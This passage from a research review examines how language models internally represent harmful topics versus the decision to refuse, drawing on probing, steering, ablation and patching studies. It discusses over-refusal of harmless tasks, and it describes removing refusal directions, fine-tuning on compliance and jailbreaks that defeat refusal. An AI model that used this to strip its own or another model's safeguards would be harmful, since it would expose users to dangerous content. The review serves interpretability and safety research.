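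For this reply to explain the results, base models would have to decline harmful requests very often. If a base model declined 20% of harmful requests and no harmless ones, a probe that detected only these decisions would be right on 20% of the harmful prompts and all of the harmless ones, or 60% of a balanced set. This is far below the 95% that Zhou and colleagues report. An inclination to decline that was too weak to change most replies could separate the prompts better. To test this, researchers would need to collect the base models' replies and train probes on whether the models declined.

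The logit lens gives this reply little support, since it showed only neutral words in the middle layers of the base version of Llama-2-7B.

The comparison also can't rule out that chat models make a decision in their early layers. When a probe already scores close to 100% on a base model, later training can hardly raise the score, even if it adds a refusal signal in the same layers. Zhou and colleagues also drew two-dimensional maps that place similar activations close together. In most chat models, the two kinds of request formed clearly separate groups after eight or nine layers, while in base models they did not separate well. Like the similarity curves, the maps suggest that later training makes an existing difference much larger.

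### How a topic detector can predict refusal

A probe that detects only harm can score well as a predictor of refusal, but not when the comparison is limited to harmful prompts. Take a detector that recognizes harmful requests perfectly and contains no information about the model's decision. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones, and the test set contains 100 of each. The detector predicts a refusal for every harmful prompt and an answer for every harmless one:

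accuracy = (90 refused harmful prompts + 98 answered harmless prompts) / 200 = 94%

The AUC over all 200 prompts is also about 0.94. But the detector gives all 100 harmful prompts the same score, so it can't identify the ten that the model will answer, and its AUC within the harmful prompts is 0.5, the same as chance. Its AUC within the harmless prompts is also 0.5, for the same reason.

Real refusal rates give similar results. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recorded how often four models refused the 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in JailbreakBench. The last two columns below, calculated from these rates, compare a perfect topic detector with a rule that gives the same prediction for every prompt.

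| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy of a perfect topic detector | Accuracy of the best constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 91% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 90.5% | 51.5% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 89.5% | 55.5% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 38% | 1% | 68.5% | 80.5% |

For three of the models, a refusal probe with 90% accuracy might be detecting only whether a request is harmful. Mistral answers most harmful requests, so a perfect detector of harmful topics would predict its refusals less accurately than a rule that always predicts an answer. A probe could score 100% on source labels in Mistral's first layers and still predict its replies poorly.

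The models Frank studied show a similar gap between recognizing a subject and responding to it. When he asked four of them about Tiananmen Square in Chinese, one produced propaganda, one gave facts, one made things up and one deflected. Probes separated sensitive prompts from the rest with 100% accuracy in all four, but this was measured only on the data used to train the probes.

Frank calls the step from a recognized subject to a kind of response "routing", and argues that models learn it in later training. To test this, he changed the activations of four models along the direction that separates political prompts from the controls:

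h′ = h − α(h·v)v

Here v is the political direction, scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the change. Three of the models then gave accurate answers to questions they had previously censored. The fourth often described the wrong historical events.

Frank describes this as removing the political direction v, but only α = 1 would remove it exactly. At α = 2, the part of the activation along v is reversed but keeps its original size, and most of Qwen3-8B's refusals persisted. They disappeared at α = 8, where that part is reversed and seven times its original size. The experiment shows that a strong push against the direction changes the reply, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally needs this direction to refuse.

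His results also show a limit of labelling replies only as refusals or answers, because slanted replies would count as answers. In one family of models, the refusal rate on politically sensitive prompts fell from 25% to zero over three generations, while slanted answers became more common.

### A refusal signal beyond the question's text

Kazei combined outcome labels, text-only baselines and a comparison within one kind of question. He studied refusals caused by lack of knowledge, not refusals of harmful requests. He asked 784 factual questions of Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 28 layers. It answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and refused 147.

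The model refused 147 questions, all about events after its training data ends. Nearly all of these questions mention a year, so a probe could predict refusals partly from a date such as 2025, just as a probe in the studies of harmful requests could rely on the harmful topic. Kazei therefore trained a probe only on questions about these later events, to separate the 147 that the model refused from the 246 it answered wrongly.

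He compared the probe with four text-only classifiers. One used word frequencies in each question, and another used numerical features of the text. A third also used the subject area, and the fourth also used the question's category of expected difficulty. The probe's best accuracy was 9.6 percentage points higher than the best text-only classifier's. The probe's accuracy varied by about two points between parts of the data, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

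The advantage was 7.4 points when Kazei included wrong answers about earlier events. The same kind of comparison gave 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise. Llama refused almost every question about later events that it didn't answer correctly, so there were few wrong answers to compare. On two other collections of factual questions, a probe for Llama's refusals beat the text-only classifiers by 18 and 25 points.

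In Qwen3-1.7B, a probe could tell with high accuracy from the early layers onward whether a question was about later events. It reached 98.2% at its best layer, but text features alone gave about 95%. The accuracy of the probe for refusals and wrong answers instead rose through the network and was highest at the last layer. In Gemma, the best layer for refusal was 19 of 26, or 73% of the depth.

The probe's accuracy rises gradually, so refusal may be readable before the late peak. At the last layer, the probe may also be partly detecting the word the model is about to write, which is usually "As" in these refusals.

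The size of the advantage is also somewhat uncertain. Kazei chose the probe's best result from 29 sets of activations, including the embedding, but had only four text-only classifiers to choose from. He estimates that this difference could produce margins within a couple of points of zero. Many questions came from the same templates, so near-copies could appear in both the training and test data, which could help both the probe and the text-only classifiers.

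Kazei did not test whether the direction for refusals when the model doesn't know an answer is the same as the one for refusing harmful requests. A model may reach these two kinds of refusal at different depths.

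## Prompts on which topic and outcome disagree

Kazei limited the influence of topic by comparing questions of a single kind, some refused and some answered. For harmful requests, similar evidence comes from mismatched prompts, which are harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Perfect readouts of topic and outcome would make opposite predictions only on these prompts. For example, the question about strangling options has a harmless topic, but Llama 3 refused it, so its outcome groups it with the bomb-making requests.

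### Where the mismatched prompts fall

Zhao and colleagues ran a clustering test on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B (32 layers each) and Qwen2-7B (28 layers), all in their chat versions. At each layer, they averaged the activations for harmful prompts that the model refused and, separately, for harmless prompts that it answered. These two averages are the cluster centres. They then scored the activation h of each mismatched prompt:

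s = cos(h, refused harmful centre) − cos(h, answered harmless centre)

If a prompt's cosine similarity is 0.71 with the refused harmful centre and 0.64 with the answered harmless one, its score is 0.07. A positive score places the prompt with the refused harmful requests, and a negative score places it with the answered harmless ones. The expected signs depend on what separates the clusters:

| Mismatched prompts | Clusters separated by topic | Clusters separated by outcome |
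|---|---|---|
| Harmful, answered | Positive | Negative |
| Harmless, refused | Negative | Positive |

Zhao and colleagues averaged the scores within each mismatched group. At the instruction-end position, both groups' averages mostly matched topic across the layers of all three models. At the final prompt position, they matched outcome, starting in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama-2. The researchers suspect that Llama-2 is less capable and needs more layers to reach a decision, but they did not test this.

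They also scored the tokens just before the instruction-end position and those between it and the final prompt position, averaging over layers 9 to 20. The instruction-end position was the only one where both groups' scores matched their topic in all three models.

### What the score compares

The sign of s shows whether topic or outcome has the larger effect on the activation, but not whether the smaller effect is absent.

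Suppose topic shifts an activation by T along one direction, towards +T for harmful prompts and −T for harmless ones. Outcome shifts it by O along a perpendicular direction, towards +O for refused prompts and −O for answered ones. The refused harmful centre is then at (T, O) and the answered harmless centre at (−T, −O). An answered harmful prompt is at (T, −O), and its score is:

s = 2(T² − O²) / (T² + O²)

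With T = 3 and O = 1, the score is 1.6, so the prompt is grouped by topic. With T = 3 and O = 4, the score is −0.56, so the prompt is grouped by outcome. A large component shared by all prompts would bring both scores closer to zero without changing their signs.

In the case with O = 1, a probe trained on all four kinds of prompt could still read the outcome perfectly if activations varied little along that direction. The pattern therefore changes from topic to outcome at the layer where the outcome becomes more strongly represented than the topic, and refusal may be readable well before that layer. The late change in Llama-2 could mean that the model represents the coming refusal late, or that it represents it early but at first more weakly than the topic.

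The early pattern in Llama-3 and Qwen2 is more striking because the outcome-related difference is already the larger of the two, but wording could also produce this pattern. The refused harmless prompts came from XSTest and contain alarming words, while the harmful requests that a model answers may be worded more mildly. If the activations reflected only how alarming the words were, refused harmless prompts would cluster with refused harmful ones, and mildly worded harmful prompts would cluster with answered harmless ones.

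Refused harmless prompts fall on opposite sides at the two positions even though the wording is the same, so wording alone doesn't easily explain the difference. Wording could explain it only if the alarming words affected the activations at the template tokens more than those at the last word of the request. Testing a text-only classifier on the mismatched prompts would show how well wording predicts the outcome.

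### Removing the closing template tokens

Zhao and colleagues chose the two positions after noticing that models refuse less often when the closing template tokens are missing. On harmful requests from AdvBench, removing these tokens reduced the refusal rate from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3-8B, from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2-7B, and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2-7B. They suggest that models may not form a refusal signal until they process the template tokens.

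The same figures show that refusal often does not depend on the template tokens. Attention runs only backwards, so the activations at the instruction-end position are identical whether or not template tokens follow. Without the template, the model begins its reply from that position, and it still refused most of the requests. By the last layer, the activation there must therefore already favour the opening of a refusal for many harmful prompts. This fits the example above, in which outcome is present but has a smaller effect than topic.

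Some of the drop may have little to do with refusal, because a model may just continue the user's message when the closing tokens are missing. Zhao and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained one of a list of common refusal phrases, so such a continuation would count as an answer. But the printed examples include real compliance. Without the closing tokens, Llama-2 wrote a fake news article about a political candidate, which it refused to write under the normal template.

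### Different prompts at the two positions

The reversal between positions is weaker evidence for answered harmful prompts than for refused harmless ones, because the researchers probably used different answered harmful prompts at the two positions. For the final prompt position, they had to draw on Sorry-Bench to find enough. For the instruction-end position, their appendix indicates that they used prompts the models answered when the closing tokens were missing. Such prompts were much easier to find.

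The centre for refused harmful prompts was computed from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, but many of the answered harmful prompts came from Sorry-Bench. At the final prompt position, these answered prompts might lie far from that centre because the model was going to answer them, or because Sorry-Bench requests differ in subject and style.

Later in the same paper, the researchers used the instruction-end position to test harmful prompts that the model had answered under the normal template. They averaged each prompt's score over all layers and classified the prompt as harmful if the average was positive. They used somewhat different centres, calculated from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The table gives the share of mismatched prompts that fell on the side matching their topic.

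| Model | Harmless prompts the model refused | Harmful prompts the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 91.6% | 54.6% |

The averages in the clustering test hide this variation between prompts. In Llama-2, nearly every mismatched prompt clusters with others on its topic. In Qwen2, the harmful prompts that the model answers are split almost evenly between clustering by topic and by outcome, so their average score is a poor guide to any one of them.

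The prompts on the harmless side may not be true mismatches. A dataset's labels record what its creators considered harmful, but the model may represent a borderline request as harmless and answer it for that reason. The topic, as the model represents it, would then agree with the outcome. The threshold of zero could also be wrong, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Harm and refusal as different directions

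If topic and outcome have separate effects, the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones should differ from the direction that separates refused prompts from answered ones. Zhao and colleagues took the harm direction from the instruction-end position and the refusal direction from the final prompt position, and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama-2. (They also added each direction to the model's activations, which had different effects on its judgements of harm.)

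Other papers report similar results in other models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) gives a cosine of 0.16 for GPT-OSS, a model that reasons before it answers. In its comparison of four models, refusal appeared to depend on harm in two and on moral content more broadly in a third, while the fourth was unclear. *HARC* (2026) finds that the similarity between the two directions changes with depth and is lowest in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

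In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the harm direction best separates refusals from answers at layer 9, about halfway through the network, where the two groups' averages were 0.95 standard deviations apart. If the values in each group follow a normal distribution, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.75. The harm direction alone therefore predicts the outcome better than chance, but far less well than classifiers trained on outcomes, for which Howard and colleagues report AUCs above 0.99.

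The same paper measured how the activation changes when the model refuses. The cosine between this change and the harm direction does not exceed 0.10 at any layer. The size of the change grows from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18, the last layer. Some of this growth may occur only because activations usually become larger as layers add to the residual stream. Dividing each change by the typical size of an activation at that layer would show how much growth remains.

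### Harmless tasks with alarming text

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, March 2026) studies over-refusals that arise when a harmless task contains alarming text. One example is a request to analyse the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?" The answer would be a label such as "negative", so a refusal is a mistake.

Researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) five tasks: sentiment analysis, translation, rephrasing, decryption and answering questions from a supplied text. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was a refusal. The researchers then trained linear probes on activations at the final token.

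A probe for the requested task was 80% accurate at the first layer and 99% accurate by layer 6, about 19% of the way through the network. The researchers expected this, because every prompt for a given task uses the same instruction. A probe that separated over-refused prompts from answered ones improved more gradually and was most accurate in the middle layers, well after the task was readable.

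The model over-refused only 48 prompts, 28 in translation and 20 in sentiment analysis. It answered 138 prompts in the four tasks that the researchers treat as harmless (all except rephrasing), including 74 in decryption and question answering, where it never over-refused. If the probe was trained on all four tasks, predicting refusal from the task alone would therefore give an AUC of 0.79.

The task is almost fully readable by layer 6, so it can't explain much of the probe's improvement after that. The text inside the task could explain it, because some of that text came from Alpaca's everyday instructions and some from XSTest. If the model mostly refused the prompts with XSTest text, a probe could improve in the middle layers by recognizing that the quoted text was alarming. Comparing only prompts with XSTest text within one task would be a better test, but it would include at most 28 refusals.

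Maskey and colleagues also trained a probe to separate over-refusals from refusals of harmful requests, and it was almost perfect from the first layer. They warn that the two sets of prompts come from different datasets and use different words, so the result may reflect the input text rather than two kinds of refusal.

Their clustering results look different from those of Zhao and colleagues. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when activations are close to others in their own group and far from the nearest other group. The score peaked at 0.45 at layer 12 when they grouped prompts by the five tasks, but reached only 0.17, at a later layer, when they grouped prompts within a task by whether the model refused or answered. Over-refused prompts lay among the answered prompts for the same task, whereas Zhao and colleagues found them closer to the centre of the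 refused harmful prompts.

The two results are compatible. With only two centres, every prompt has to fall on one side or the other, and a small shift towards refusal can decide which. When the groups also differ by task, the task can have a much larger effect than that shift.

The researchers later extended the dataset to 12 tasks and 3,725 prompts, and found that the model may refuse a text in one task and process it in another. The over-refusal rate was 24.0% for picking out keywords, 1.6% for labeling parts of speech and 0.5% for shuffling the words. The silhouette pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, with clear clusters for tasks and much weaker ones for refusal.

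### Probes trained on compliance and refusal

*EmoRSS*, published in October 2026, took 512 requests, half of them harmful, from four collections and made two versions of each. One version opens with a sentence in which the user describes feeling calm, and the other with a sentence about anxiety or distress. The paper trained its probes on outcome labels for the calm versions of half the requests.

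At the final prompt position, AUC peaked at 0.998 in Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 22 of 32, and at 0.990 in Qwen3-8B, at layer 25 of 36. Both layers are about 70% of the way through the network. Refusal may have become readable before these peaks.

Topic and outcome agree on most of these prompts, so topic alone would give a high AUC. On the validation requests, Llama refused about 17% of the harmless ones and answered none of the harmful ones. Qwen3 refused about 6% of the harmless ones and answered about 2% of the harmful ones. At these rates, a perfect topic detector would have an AUC of 0.93 for Llama and 0.96 for Qwen3. If the training requests had similar rates, the probes must be using more than a yes-or-no representation of harm.

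The probes may still be using a graded measure of danger. Suppose the harmless requests that the model refuses seem slightly more dangerous than those it answers. A probe that measured degrees of danger could then rank all the requests almost perfectly without any separate signal for the decision. Llama answered none of the harmful validation requests, so this can't be tested on answered harmful prompts there.

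In the early and middle layers, a probe at the end of the user's turn does as well as, or slightly better than, one at the final prompt position. From layer 15 in Llama (47% of the depth) and layer 18 in Qwen3 (50%) onward, the probe at the final position does better, and its advantage grows. One possible explanation is that both positions carry information about the topic early on, and that in the second half of the network the final position also gains information specific to the reply.

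The difference is small, however. At the best layers, the end of the user's turn still has an AUC of 0.988 in Llama and 0.981 in Qwen3, both well above what a perfect topic detector would score. A good deal of information about the outcome therefore seems readable there too, even though Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the instruction-end position grouped mostly by topic.

The paired versions keep the request the same while the outcome changes. For example, Qwen3-8B wrote a story about a character who uses heroin when the user said they felt calm, but refused when the user described powerful anxiety. Across harmless requests, the distressed opening raised the refusal rate from 17.2% to 21.4% in Llama and from 6.3% to 22.9% in Qwen3. On average, it also moved the activations towards refusal along the direction the probe had learned.

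The topic can't explain this movement, because both versions make the same request. The probe also couldn't have learned to associate distressed wording with refusal, since it was trained only on calm versions. Harmful requests did not move consistently in either direction, which counts against the idea that distressed wording always pushes activations towards refusal. But the researchers measured the movement only at layers 22 and 25, so the result isn't evidence of a refusal signal in the early layers.

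### Comparing only harmful prompts

Limiting the comparison to harmful prompts removes the broad difference between harmful and harmless topics, though the prompts may still differ in severity or subject. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, compared 41 harmful prompts that a 28-layer Qwen model refused with 29 that it answered. The best difference-in-means direction separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.727 at layer 27, and a trained linear probe reached about 0.85 at layer 21. Both results come from the start of the reply rather than the prompt. The true values may well be lower, because the sample is small and the layers were chosen for their high scores.

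### How labelling errors build up in a small group

Mismatched prompts are rare, so a few labelling errors can make up a large share of the prompts labelled as mismatched. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests, refuses 980 and answers 20. A list of refusal phrases that misses 2% of the refusals will label about 20 refused prompts as answered. The "answered" group will then contain about 40 prompts, about half of which the model refused.

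The list is 98% accurate overall, but even a perfect readout of the outcome would place half of this group with the refused prompts. If the correctly and incorrectly labelled prompts have scores of similar size, the group's average will be close to zero. A researcher could take this as evidence that the activations don't reflect the outcome, or reflect it only in later layers.

A phrase list can also count a prompt as refused when the reply is helpful but contains "sorry" or "I cannot". Using a language model as the judge avoids some of these errors. Maskey and colleagues checked GPT-4o's judgements against those of another company's model, which agreed in 95.2% of the cases it judged. The disagreements could easily be concentrated among replies that are hard to classify.

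Some replies are hard to classify even for a person. *EmoRSS* uses separate categories for refusals and for replies that express sympathy without addressing the request. Neither helps the user, but a phrase list would probably detect only the refusals.

### The ceiling set by sampling

A chat model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal in one run and an answer in another. The activations before the reply can determine the probability of a refusal, but they contain no information about the random choices made afterwards.

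Suppose a model refuses each prompt in a set in 70% of runs. Always predicting a refusal will be right 70% of the time, and no probe can do better, however much it can read from the activations. A probe's expected AUC can't exceed 0.5, because a prompt refused in one run is no different from a prompt answered in another.

More generally, if the model refuses a prompt with probability q, the most likely outcome occurs with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. The highest accuracy that a probe can be expected to reach is the average of this value over all prompts:

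ceiling = average of max(q, 1 − q)

If 90 of 100 prompts each lead to the same outcome on every run and the other 10 lead to a refusal in 70% of runs, accuracy can be at most 97% on the whole set but only 70% on the 10 variable prompts. Sampling therefore barely limits accuracy on ordinary datasets, where most prompts are clear cases. It can matter much more for mismatched prompts, which are more likely to be close calls for the model.

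Sampling also affects which prompts count as mismatched. Suppose a model refuses each of 950 harmful prompts in 98% of runs and each of another 50 in 30% of runs. In a single run, it will answer about 19 of the 950 and 35 of the 50. About a third of the answered prompts would be ones the model nearly always refuses. A probe that correctly predicts a refusal for these prompts would appear to be wrong.

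Researchers can remove the randomness by having the model always choose its most probable token, as Howard and colleagues did. A probe could then in principle reach 100% accuracy, apart from errors caused by small numerical differences between runs. But the labels don't show how close the model was to the other outcome. If the first word determines whether the model refuses or answers, a prompt with a 51% chance of the refusing word is labeled a refusal and one with a 49% chance is labeled an answer, although their activations may be almost identical.

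Another option is to sample several replies to each prompt and have the probe predict how often the model refuses. Epifantsev and colleagues grouped their questions by how often the model refused when they tracked refusal words through the layers. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected a larger set of 70,080 replies by running 876 harmful prompts 20 times on each of four models. The 20 runs were split evenly across four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens.

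Even 20 runs give only a rough estimate of a prompt's refusal rate. If the true rate is 70%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points with 20 runs and about 20 points with five. Because the rate may change with temperature, an estimate for one temperature would have to use only the five runs at that temperature. A prompt refused in three of five runs could easily have a true rate anywhere from 40% to 80%, so a probe's errors on such prompts may come from the label rather than the layer it reads.

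## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe could correctly predict every refusal, on both ordinary and mismatched prompts, and still detect something the model does not use in deciding whether to refuse. For example, the model may represent how alarming a request sounds, and that representation may accompany refusals without causing them. Only experiments that change the activations can show whether the model uses what the probe detects.

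### Information that goes unused

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) shows that a model can fail to use information that a probe can read from its last layer. When a model chose the wrong answer from about 50 candidates, a linear probe on that layer still identified the right one 73.9% of the time, or 37 times as often as chance.

Harm can also remain readable in a model that has partly stopped refusing. Zhao and colleagues further trained chat models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance. The models began to accept harmful requests they had not seen in training, but the harm score at the instruction-end position hardly changed. The researchers report similar results for their refusal score at the final prompt position, so an activation can stay close to those of refused prompts even when the model answers.

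*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* tests whether refusal depends on moral content in OLMo-3-7B. A linear probe detected moral content with 100% accuracy at all 25 stages of training tested, including stages before the model learned to refuse. The study also exchanged parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests. As it exchanged more of the moral content, the effect on the model's moral judgements kept growing, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what a single harm direction produced. The paper estimates that about three quarters of the input to refusal lies outside the moral content. The sample is small, and the same kind of exchange gave a different result in Llama-3.1-8B.

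A probe can also give the most weight to features that have little effect on the model's output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found this in *Decodability is Not Causality* for a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-IT, which has 42 layers, to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly, and used a sparse autoencoder to split its layer 20 activations into features. They then ranked the features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

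The researchers then removed groups of features and counted how often the answer changed:

- Features near the top of both rankings changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many the researchers removed.
- Features near the top of the probe's ranking only changed about 6%.
- Random features changed 1%.

The first group's larger effect is expected, because the researchers chose those features partly for their influence on the answer. The weak effect of the probe's other top features is more informative. The difference shrank to 12.2% against 8.5% when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The probe's weights were therefore a poor but not useless guide to what the model used.

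### What a change at one layer can locate

Researchers intervene on activations in three main ways. Steering adds a direction to test whether a signal is enough to produce a behaviour. Ablation removes a direction to test whether the model needs the signal. Activation patching copies an activation from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, point out that patching makes it easier to target single tokens but requires prompts with a similar structure so that their tokens can be matched.

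A successful intervention at one layer does not show that the layer computed the signal, because the residual stream carries information forward. Suppose that layer 10 of a 32-layer model adds a refusal signal to the stream, that only layer 18 responds to it, and that no layer erases it. A probe will then find the signal after every layer from 10 to 32. Removing it has these effects:

| Where the researcher removes the signal | Result |
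|---|---|
| Before layer 10 | No effect, because layer 10 has not yet added the signal |
| Between layers 10 and 18 | The model no longer refuses |
| After layer 18 | No effect, because layer 18 has already responded |

A single intervention after layer 15 would show only that the signal was present by then and that a later step depended on it. Intervening after each layer would show where the signal appeared and where the model used it. The probe would find only the layer where the signal appeared.

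Steering gives less information about when a signal normally appears. In this example, a researcher could add the signal after layer 5 and cause a refusal at layer 18, even though the model never produces the signal that early on its own.

### Choosing a layer by its effect

Arditi and colleagues chose a layer by measuring the effect of interventions rather than probe accuracy. They calculated a candidate refusal direction at each layer and at several positions in the closing template, and compared how much adding or removing each candidate changed the model's tendency to refuse. They excluded candidates that greatly altered the model's predictions on harmless prompts, as well as those from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might affect only the opening words of a refusal.

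The table gives the chosen layers for eight of the 13 models. The researchers number the layers from 0 here and record the activation at the start of each layer, so layer 12 means the activation after twelve layers of processing.

| Model | Chosen layer | Number of layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 21 | 80 | 26% |
| Llama-3-70B | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 32 | 38% |
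| Llama-2-7B | 14 | 32 | 44% |
| Gemma-7B | 14 | 28 | 50% |
| Gemma-2B | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| Qwen-1.8B | 15 | 24 | 63% |
| Qwen-72B | 62 | 80 | 78% |

The chosen layers come well after the point where probes become accurate. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-70B, for example, Zhou and colleagues' linear classifiers were already more than 97% accurate after six layers.

The model may still use the earlier information despite these figures. Arditi and colleagues looked for the best candidate, not the first that worked, and a direction from an earlier layer might have had nearly as large an effect. The chosen layer also may not be the one that determines whether the model refuses. The researchers removed the direction at other layers too, so the result shows where they could measure the most useful direction.

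### Refusing to explain how to make a pie

Activation patching can narrow down both the layer and the token. *Refusal mechanisms*, a forum post from December 2023, describes patching experiments on Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers. The results are preliminary. They come from 32 short requests of the form "Tell me how to make a bomb" or "Tell me how to make a pie", and the post illustrates many of the results with only one reply each.

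The experimenters copied activations from a harmful request into a harmless one, one layer and one token at a time. They measured the effect of each copy as the score for "Sorry" as the first word of the reply minus the score for "Sure". Two of the effects were expected, because copying the activation for "bomb" onto "pie" in an early layer amounts to changing the word in the request, and copying the activation at the final prompt position in a late layer transfers the reply the model is about to give.

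The third effect, which was unexpected, came from the first token of the closing template, an opening bracket. This token also had a strong influence at layers 5 to 15, or roughly 16% to 50% of the depth. When the experimenters copied its activation at layer 9 from the bomb request to the pie request, the model refused to explain "how to make a pie or any other harmful or illegal item". The copied activation transferred the inclination to refuse, but the model still had the right task because the activation for "pie" itself was unchanged.

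Most of the signal at the bracket came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10. Copying the output of just six heads produced a friendly reply that warned against pies containing illegal ingredients. Doubling the strength of those outputs produced outright refusals. For example, the model declined to explain how to make a teddy bear on the grounds that it could not help create a "living being".

From these results, the post proposes that refusal takes three steps: early layers represent the task, early-to-middle layers compute whether it is harmful, and middle-to-late layers combine the two into a refusal. This order fits other evidence from this model. The bracket's influential layers are mostly the same as the safety layers that Li and colleagues found by scaling weights, and refusal words appear later.

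But the pie experiment can't show that the copied signal represents harm. The signal might instead represent an inclination to refuse, which would also lead to a refusal that mentions pie. The model would then add the mention of harm as it writes, since Llama-2's refusals often include one.

### A question that separates harm from refusal

Making a harmless request seem harmful should cause a model to refuse it, as should pushing the model towards refusal directly. Zhao and colleagues found that adding either their harm direction or their refusal direction to harmless requests caused refusals. In Llama-3-8B (32 layers, counted from 1), the harm direction worked best at layer 9, where the model refused 94% of the requests, and the refusal direction at layer 11, where the model refused all of them. In Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B, the harm direction caused refusals much less often than the refusal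 direction. The researchers suggest that a harm signal may not always be enough to trigger a refusal.

To separate the two directions, Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which the two should have opposite effects. They describe a harmless request to the model, such as "how to kill the lights in my room?", and ask whether it could cause harm instead of asking the model to answer it. They tell the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

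| What the added direction does | Expected reply to the request itself | Expected reply to the question about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the request seem harmful | Refusal | "Certainly" |
| Pushes the model towards negative replies | Refusal | "No" |

Without steering, the model should say "No", because turning off the lights is harmless. In Qwen2-7B, adding the harm direction to harmless requests like this one moved the replies towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harm direction changed the replies to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. The researchers report similar results for other models and other wordings of the question.

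The harm direction can make the model refuse ordinary requests, and it can also produce "Certainly". A change in how harmful the request seems explains both effects, which are hard to explain otherwise. Merely favouring negative words would not produce "Certainly", and merely favouring agreement would not cause the refusals.

The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence, because the reply to harmless requests was already "No" before steering. Adding the direction might make a request seem more harmful, which favours "Certainly", but also favour negative words such as "No". If the second effect were larger, the reply would stay "No" and the change in the model's judgement would not show. The harmful requests have the same problem, since subtracting the direction favours positive words and the reply is already "Certainly". The researchers found that subtracting the direction from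 harmless requests tends to produce "Certainly", which suggests that it acts partly on the choice between positive and negative words. Neutral answer options such as "A" and "B" would show more clearly whether it also changes the judgement.

The test shows that the model can use a representation of harm separately from an inclination to refuse, but not that it computes one before the other. In Llama-3-8B, steering works best at layer 9 for harm and layer 11 for refusal, which is consistent with the model computing harm first. However, the two directions come from different token positions, and the best layer for adding a signal may not be the layer where it normally appears. Zhao and colleagues say that they did not study what different layers contribute to refusal, and that their results show only that the two representations can be separated.

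### One layer or many

Later experiments give little evidence that refusal depends on a single layer. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) tests models that accept spoken requests. In Qwen2.5-Omni, whose language model has 28 layers, removing a direction at layer 16 lowered a score for the inclination to refuse by 7.10. Removing the corresponding direction where the audio enters the language model lowered the score by only 0.013.

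The effect was small at layer 8, rose from layer 14 and was largest at layers 15 to 18. At layer 26, it was still about half its peak size. At most two layers remain after layer 26, so much of the signal's influence must act through the last steps of the network. The other four models in the study also showed the largest effects in the middle or late layers of the language model.

The size of the effect depends on the prompts used to find the direction. When the study used harmless prompts from XSTest, which contain alarming words, the effect at layer 16 fell from 7.10 to 1.79. Much of the original effect may therefore have come from differences in topic or wording. The new effect was still far larger than the one at layer 8.

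A wide band of layers can be influential even if refusal is not redundant. A single layer may have added the signal, which then persisted in the residual stream while several later layers responded to it. Alternatively, several layers may each add their own signal. If later layers fully restored a removed signal, removing it at one layer would have little effect. The large effects in Qwen2.5-Omni show that later layers in this model do not fully restore it.

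*Refusal mechanisms* gives clearer evidence of redundancy in Llama-2. Six attention heads were enough to make the model refuse harmless requests. But when the experimenters switched off those heads during a harmful request, or replaced the heads' output with output from a harmless request, the model still refused strongly. Other parts of the network must also have been able to cause refusal.

Removing one part of a model at a time can mislead researchers when the parts are redundant. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signals add up to more than 1, and two routes each contribute 2. If a researcher removes either route, the total is still 2 and the model still refuses, so the researcher might conclude that neither route matters. If the researcher instead adds the signal from either route to a harmless request, the model refuses, which might suggest that each route controls the behaviour.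 Only removing both routes at once would show that the model needs at least one of them to refuse.

Refusal may also have parts that act at different depths, which a single onset layer would not show. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, Khindkar and Povarova identified two components, one linked to dangerous content and the other to evasive replies in which the model talks about itself. They tested layers 9, 20 and 31 of 42. Removing the evasive-reply component had a detectable effect at all three layers, while removing the dangerous-content component had one only at layers 20 and 31.

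### From the request to the closing template

The tokens that matter most to refusal also change with depth. Kumar and Ahuja showed this in May 2026 with jailbreaks that had succeeded against chat models. For each jailbreak, they ran the plain version of the request, which the model refused. They copied small parts of the activations from the refused run into the jailbreak run to find the fewest changes that would restore the refusal.

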